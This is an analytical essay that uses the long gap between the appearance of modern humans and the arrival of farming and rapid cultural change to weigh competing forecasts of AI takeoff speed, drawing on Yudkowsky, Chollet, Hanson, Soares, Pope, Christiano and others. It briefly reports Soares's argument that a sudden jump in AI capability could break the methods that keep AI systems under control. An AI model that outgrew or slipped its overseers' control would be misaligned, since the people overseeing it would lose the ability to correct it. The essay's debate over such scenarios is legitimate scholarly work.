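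Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of compounding therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long the round takes.

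People used the gains from farming, science and computers to feed more people and build better tools, but, as Yudkowsky points out, they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Human history is therefore not an example of an intelligence explosion in this sense, but it does bear on the narrower question of how long a new problem-solving capacity may exist before it has large effects.

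### The argument from the human case

If people 100,000 years ago had minds like ours, general problem-solvers existed for almost 90,000 years before anyone farmed and even longer before anyone built a factory. In that case, the ability to solve problems is not enough to bring quick results, and an AI system with superhuman abilities might also achieve little for a long time.

If people 100,000 years ago already had the capacity for modern behavior, their case shows that a capacity can exist long before it is used. Klein denies that they had it. Tattersall comes closest to this argument, holding that the brain was ready for symbolic thought long before anyone used it that way. Even if he is right, one such delay does not make another likely.

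We also can't infer much from the human delay about how long a delay in AI would last. A delay of 50,000 years is about 1,800 human generations. If each new AI model counts as a generation and one appears every six months, 1,800 generations would take 900 years. But perhaps the delay depends on how often learners copy their predecessors and improve on them. AI systems that did this once a day would complete 1,800 rounds in about five years, and systems that did it once an hour would take eleven weeks. We can't determine from archaeology which of these rates to use.

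The modern skeleton also came at the end of millions of years of change in the body, whereas the first beads came near the start of a long growth in culture. The length of the delay therefore depends on which events are compared. It is long if measured from the modern brain to established cities, but there is hardly any delay if measured to the first prepared-core tools, which are about as old as the species. The same ambiguity affects AI, because a system may succeed at a task once in a laboratory years before it can do it reliably.

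### Brains and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet makes the best-known argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings. His essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) says the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence is stored in civilization, and that our surroundings currently limit us more than our brains do.

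On this view, the long delay is unsurprising because people 100,000 years ago had the brain but lacked most of the rest of the system. This view is close to Sterelny's and Renfrew's accounts of how culture built up.

In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet does not deny that systems can improve themselves, and he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he thinks self-improvement seldom becomes explosive, because improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. If AI does half the work of a research project 1,000 times as fast, and people do the other half at their usual speed, the project goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work, the project goes about ten times as fast. Going faster still would require speeding up the remaining tenth, which might consist of growing cells or waiting for a telescope.

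Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owners reshape their environment, and Yudkowsky replied that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also noted that ability can rise quickly without programs redesigning themselves, as had recently happened with the board game Go.

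The reply about chimpanzees is fair, but a chimpanzee watching people 200,000 years ago would have seen skilled hunters with fire and stone tools, not a superpower. The example shows what human brains could do after a very long period of accumulation. Chollet's argument has a different weakness, which is that an AI system trained on much of the world's writing already has the written part of civilization in its surroundings, unlike people 200,000 years ago.

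The economist Robin Hanson also stresses what minds gain from one another, a subject he and Yudkowsky began debating publicly and at length in late 2008. Hanson holds that our ancestors pulled ahead of other primates mainly because they could copy and share what others had learned, and he expects AI to advance in the same way, through many contributions across an economy.

Hanson also forecasts fast growth. In a model he published in 1998, computers can do skilled human work, so investors can in effect buy more workers. According to Yudkowsky, the model led Hanson to conclude that the world economy would double in a matter of months, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth. Yudkowsky objects that the model leaves out minds smarter than any person's. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible. The two disagree mainly about whether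 one project could get far ahead of everyone else. The archaeology of the delay has little bearing on that question, since no single group of early people is known to have gotten permanently ahead of the rest.

### A fast jump by evolution's clock

If the roughly four-billion-year history of life were compressed into one year, *Homo sapiens* would appear about 40 minutes before the year ended, and farming would begin with about a minute and a half left. People who expect a sudden change from AI usually have this comparison in mind.

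Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from before our species evolved. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, a smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. He infers that better minds did not become drastically harder to produce. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so large gains in ability did not require brains a hundred times as big. He argues that if a process as inefficient as natural selection could make steady progress, researchers who also made themselves better at research should progress much faster.

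He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should have kept the saving and shrunk the brain. Instead, brains grew over the long run, so each improvement in how they worked must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Economists know the same effect from lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

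This argument is reasonable for the period when brains were growing, but that period ended at about the time the first delay began. The people of Jebel Irhoud already had brains within the modern size range. Yudkowsky himself notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and concludes that there has been no strong recent selection for size. The acceleration after 100 ka therefore happened without larger brains, so it cannot show what larger brains would have achieved. It may not even show what better-organized brains would have achieved, because researchers disagree about whether brain organization changed.

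In *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues more directly from the human case, which he calls the "one real example" we have of intelligence developing. He points out that human capabilities began to grow much faster. With machines, people far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry, and they reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineers. He expects AI systems to make a similar "sharp left turn", becoming very capable in areas far from anything in their training. Separately, he expects this to break the methods that had kept the systems under control. His argument does not rely on AI systems improving themselves, since he says people surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

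Soares's examples fit the argument from delay at least as well as they fit his own. Powered flight dates from 1903, so a graph of human airspeed would stay nearly flat for more than 99.9 percent of the time since Jebel Irhoud, then rise sharply, long after the brain evolved. Soares could answer that 300,000 years is very short for natural selection, and that what matters is how much faster the new process is than the one that built it. That is true, but it leaves open how AI's speed would compare with that of the people who build it. If AI systems were as much faster than human research as culture was than natural selection, a delay that was long on their timescale might look like a sudden jump to us.

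### Was the human jump a one-off?

Yudkowsky considers whether the jump came from a single gain that AI cannot repeat. People can pass on what they learn and chimpanzees mostly can't, so the difference between a spear and a nuclear weapon may come more from accumulated knowledge than from better brains. On this view, smarter minds could not gain as much again, because people have already crossed the threshold of being able to pass on knowledge. But he suggests that we may be only slightly past that threshold. AI systems could copy whole skills exactly, while people have to explain things to each other and often fail. He also asks why printing seems to have had larger effects than writing or speech, if the main gain came from being able to communicate at all.

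A simple calculation supports the second position. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of what earlier ones knew and adds one new unit of knowledge. The total then settles at:

K = 1 / (1 − r)

If people keep nothing, K is 1. Keeping half raises it to 2, keeping 90 percent to 10, and keeping 99 percent to 100. Because most of the gain comes near the top of the range, teaching could have improved for a very long time before culture became much richer. A population that already kept 90 percent would still gain a great deal from better copying. The model leaves out inventions that build on earlier ones, and including them would make the late rise steeper.

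In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that cultural transmission explains the whole human jump. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, so only genes carry information forward. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, compared with one step of natural selection. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

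He sees no similar waste in AI that a new method could recover. Developers put most of their computing power into a few large models, rather than training billions of systems and throwing away what they learn. Although they train each new model from scratch, each one uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing all that earlier work perfectly would add little, whereas people who kept everything from 1,000 equally productive generations would have 1,000 times as much knowledge as one generation could gather.

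Pope's explanation does not fit the first delay well. If passing on knowledge made people advance 100,000 times as fast, and our ancestors were already passing on toolmaking before our species existed, it is odd that so little changed for so long. Other animals also learn from their elders, like the chimpanzees who copied Julie's habit of wearing grass in her ear. The ability to pass on learning therefore can't have appeared suddenly. More plausibly, it improved by stages, and only accurate and well-connected learning let culture build up. This keeps Pope's main point that the explanation is cultural, but drops the idea that a single change accounts for everything. His count of brain adjustments is also a poor guide to the size of the gain, since most of them have nothing to do with knowledge worth keeping.

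Pope says rapid progress could still happen if AI systems take over much of AI research or seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks these two routes closely resemble the one people took. He compares AI systems that help train AI systems to people who work out how to teach other people, and systems that look for useful data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. He also asks why an AI system would need a billionfold advantage over the process that made it, when being clearly better at the relevant work might be enough.

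The archaeological record shows a long delay between the start of cultural transmission and the start of rapid change. Mowshowitz's timeline misses this delay, which is the part of the record that matters most here. In his timeline, *Homo sapiens* has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, cultural transmission for tens of thousands, farming for thousands and industry for centuries. A change within a few years would be a natural next step in that sequence. But people were transmitting culture long before the last few tens of thousands of years, and his dates make it look as if rapid change began when culture did.

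### Whether anyone was looking

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to expect AI to develop more smoothly than people did. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that people will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version, so somewhat weaker AI systems should already be changing the economy when the most powerful ones arrive. (A "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from ordinary usefulness to transforming the world.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate.

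*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length his argument that natural selection did not optimize for technology. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on whether it can invent things, do science or build up a culture. Small changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. When some of these changes eventually came, the effect was large and looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early, leaving fewer large jumps for later.

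A commenter on both the post and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that simple changes probably turned apes into creatures with culture, but says the real question is whether people would miss comparable changes to their AI systems. This seems right, because developers who try to improve a system's test scores could overlook something that matters greatly outside the tests, much as natural selection did not select for scientific ability. However, developers are less likely to overlook it for as long as natural selection did.

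The same argument applies to the delay, although Christiano does not make it about archaeology. People at 200 ka may have been able to make fishing nets or share their knowledge better, but nobody had set out to discover what human brains could do. Progress depended on individuals who were busy getting food. Companies now pay large numbers of people to find uses for AI, so any delay caused by nobody looking should be much shorter, though delays with other causes might not be.

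Christiano calls his forecast a slow takeoff, but his definition still requires unusually fast growth. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* reports his test, which is that world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, several times the recent rate. Yudkowsky and Christiano began their discussion of the post with a section that makes the same point, that a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand. So among these writers, only Chollet expects nothing like an explosion.

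### What each explanation implies

According to each explanation, the human delay happened because early people lacked something. The implications for AI depend on whether AI systems would lack it too.

| Explanation | What early people lacked | What it implies for a new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Late change in the brain | the ability itself | no idle capacity, so large effects should follow soon after the ability appears |
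| Small populations | enough people in contact | a wait for numbers and links, which copying may supply quickly |
| Climate | steady weather and enough plant food | a wait for outside resources, such as chips, electricity and laboratories |
| Slow building of culture | earlier inventions, good teaching, institutions | a wait for knowledge, much of which AI inherits from people |
| No single delay | different things in different places | no clear starting point, so no single waiting time |

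Of the proposed explanations, a late brain change best supports the expectation of a sudden jump. If Klein is right, a small biological change took people from slow to rapid progress within a few thousand years, and they never had unused capacity. A modest improvement to an AI system might then have very large effects. But Reich's search of the human genome counts against this explanation more directly than the others, at least if the change was a single mutation at 50 ka.

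In Henrich's model, a large population helps only because its members differ, so a company that runs thousands of copies of one good system may not escape the problem that small populations had, even if the copies can exchange messages in seconds. The best of N learners is better than the average by β ln N, where β measures how much their results vary. If copies vary half as much as people do, it takes N² copies to match N people, so matching 10,000 people would take 100 million copies. If the copies never varied, the best of them would be no better than any other. Giving copies different tasks and information would restore some of the variety, and Derex and Boyd's experiments suggest that it also helps if not everyone sees everyone else's work.

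Climate is mainly an explanation for the second delay. It suggests that an AI system may be limited, at least for a while, by things that intelligence alone can't change. No amount of intelligence would have made the ice age climate steady. The comparison is loose, because people can build power stations, but nobody 20,000 years ago could do anything about the climate. Farming also did not begin as soon as the ice age ended, so there can be a further delay after an outside limit is removed.

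If slow building caused the delay, AI has the largest head start, since a new model begins with a large share of what people have written. But some knowledge is unwritten, and many laboratory and workshop skills still pass from person to person, as in Sterelny's apprenticeships. An AI system that designed a better institution, of the kind Renfrew describes, would also have to wait for people to accept it.

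If there was no single delay, the comparison is doubtful, because how long humans took to use their abilities would differ between Senegal and western Asia. The delay may also vary for AI, with programmers using a new system within weeks and hospitals years later.

### How soon people use new AI abilities

There is now a short record of how AI abilities are put to use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that this happens slowly. It argues that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products are separate steps that move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August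 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The survey is too old to show how much people use AI in 2026, but the distinction between the three steps still holds. A wait of 40 years would seem slow to investors and frustrate them, but it is less than a thousandth of a wait of 50,000 years.

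Software offers an example of how such a delay could arise. Suppose programmers with AI write three times as much code as before, but their company releases only a third more software. Each release then takes more than twice as much code.

Chollet's bottlenecks would produce this result, because people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade someone to use it. But the same figures could arise if each release contained more improvements, or if much of the extra code had little value. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether the software had become more useful to its intended users.

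Companies that build AI will probably adopt it fastest, since their staff know the tools and can change their work to suit them. If AI came to write most of the code at such a company within a year or two, that would be very fast compared with the adoption of electric motors. But the share of code written by AI does not measure progress, and someone outside the company would need to check any figures the company gave about its own product.

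Those companies could put AI to use quickly while others do so slowly, but we couldn't tell from either rate whether AI research will speed itself up enough to cause an explosion. To judge that, we would need to know how much faster each generation of AI systems arrives because the last one helped build it.

That figure may depend on how easily a system can tell good work from bad. In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes how a system can improve by making many attempts, keeping those that score well and training on them. This works very well in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies is better, so Pope expects the process to stop helping sooner in most other fields.

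An AI system's abilities also depend on its "harness", the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. For example, a model might solve 60 percent of the puzzles in a test with a simple harness, and nearly all of them with one that helps it keep track of what it has already tried.

The model is the same both times, so the lower score shows how it performed under one set of conditions, not the limit of its capacity. Someone who had seen only the first result would wrongly conclude that the other 40 percent of the puzzles were beyond the model. Archaeologists face the same problem when they infer what a mind was capable of from the tools its owner happened to have.

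Such capacity would not necessarily lie idle for long. An unused ability can have large effects very quickly once someone supplies what it needs. On the slow-building view, this is also true of people, whose wait was long partly because nobody knew what was missing. Engineers, by contrast, can change a harness, measure the difference and try again.

The history of electric motors best fits the table's slow-building row, because the gains depended on new buildings and new ways of working. The survey fits the last row, since some people had taken up AI while most had not. Neither is evidence about the rows on population and climate. To find out whether numbers help, researchers would need to compare large and small groups of AI systems on the same long project. They would also need to measure how much research slows when chips or electricity run short, to find out whether outside resources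 are the limit. The answers for AI will not show which explanation was correct for people at 100 ka.

### How much one case can show

Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the human jump is any evidence for a sudden jump in AI. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had instead taken millions of years of steady progress, we would be less worried about a sudden jump in AI, so the jump we did see must be some evidence for one. Pope replies that whether it is depends on how likely the human jump was if new problem-solvers have no general tendency to make one.

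Suppose we start out 50 percent confident that such a tendency exists, and suppose it would have made the human jump certain. The table shows how confident we should be after learning that the jump happened.

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Confidence in the tendency afterward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

Pope thinks the last row is correct, because cultural transmission would have caused a jump in humans regardless of what is true of other optimizers. He therefore thinks the human case should not change our confidence. Soares's argument depends on something like the first row being correct. The same calculation applies to the delay. If small populations were certain to hold people back, we learn nothing from the delay about optimizers that do not have small populations.

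Mowshowitz is right that the evidence has some weight unless we are sure of the bottom row, and nobody should be that sure while the cause of the jump is in dispute. But because of that dispute, the evidence can't be strong either. The first row applies only if we have good grounds to think that nothing peculiar to people could have produced the jump, and the rival explanations include several causes that are peculiar to people. Pope's position has the opposite problem, because we would have to know the mechanism well enough to rule out everything that people and AI might share.

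Observers are also a biased sample. Yudkowsky warns that nobody is there to notice the planets where intelligence never evolved, and likewise only a species whose delay ended could write about it. Neanderthals had pigments, ornaments and large brains but died out without farming, so they may be an example of a species whose delay did not end. If we looked only at *Homo sapiens*, we would conclude that a long delay leads to rapid progress, when often it may not.

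The second delay has more than one case, since people began farming independently about ten times. But all of them began after the same change in climate, so these cases are not separate measurements of how long a capacity goes unused.

The AI record will soon be a better guide to AI than the human record, because researchers can date both when a system first does a task reliably in a test and when ordinary organizations first depend on it for that task. If the interval between the two keeps shrinking from one ability to the next, even in hospitals and factories, the argument from the human delay will be much weaker. If the interval stays at several years while test scores climb, Chollet and Hanson will have better evidence for the importance of surroundings than the 300,000-year record of stone tools can provide.
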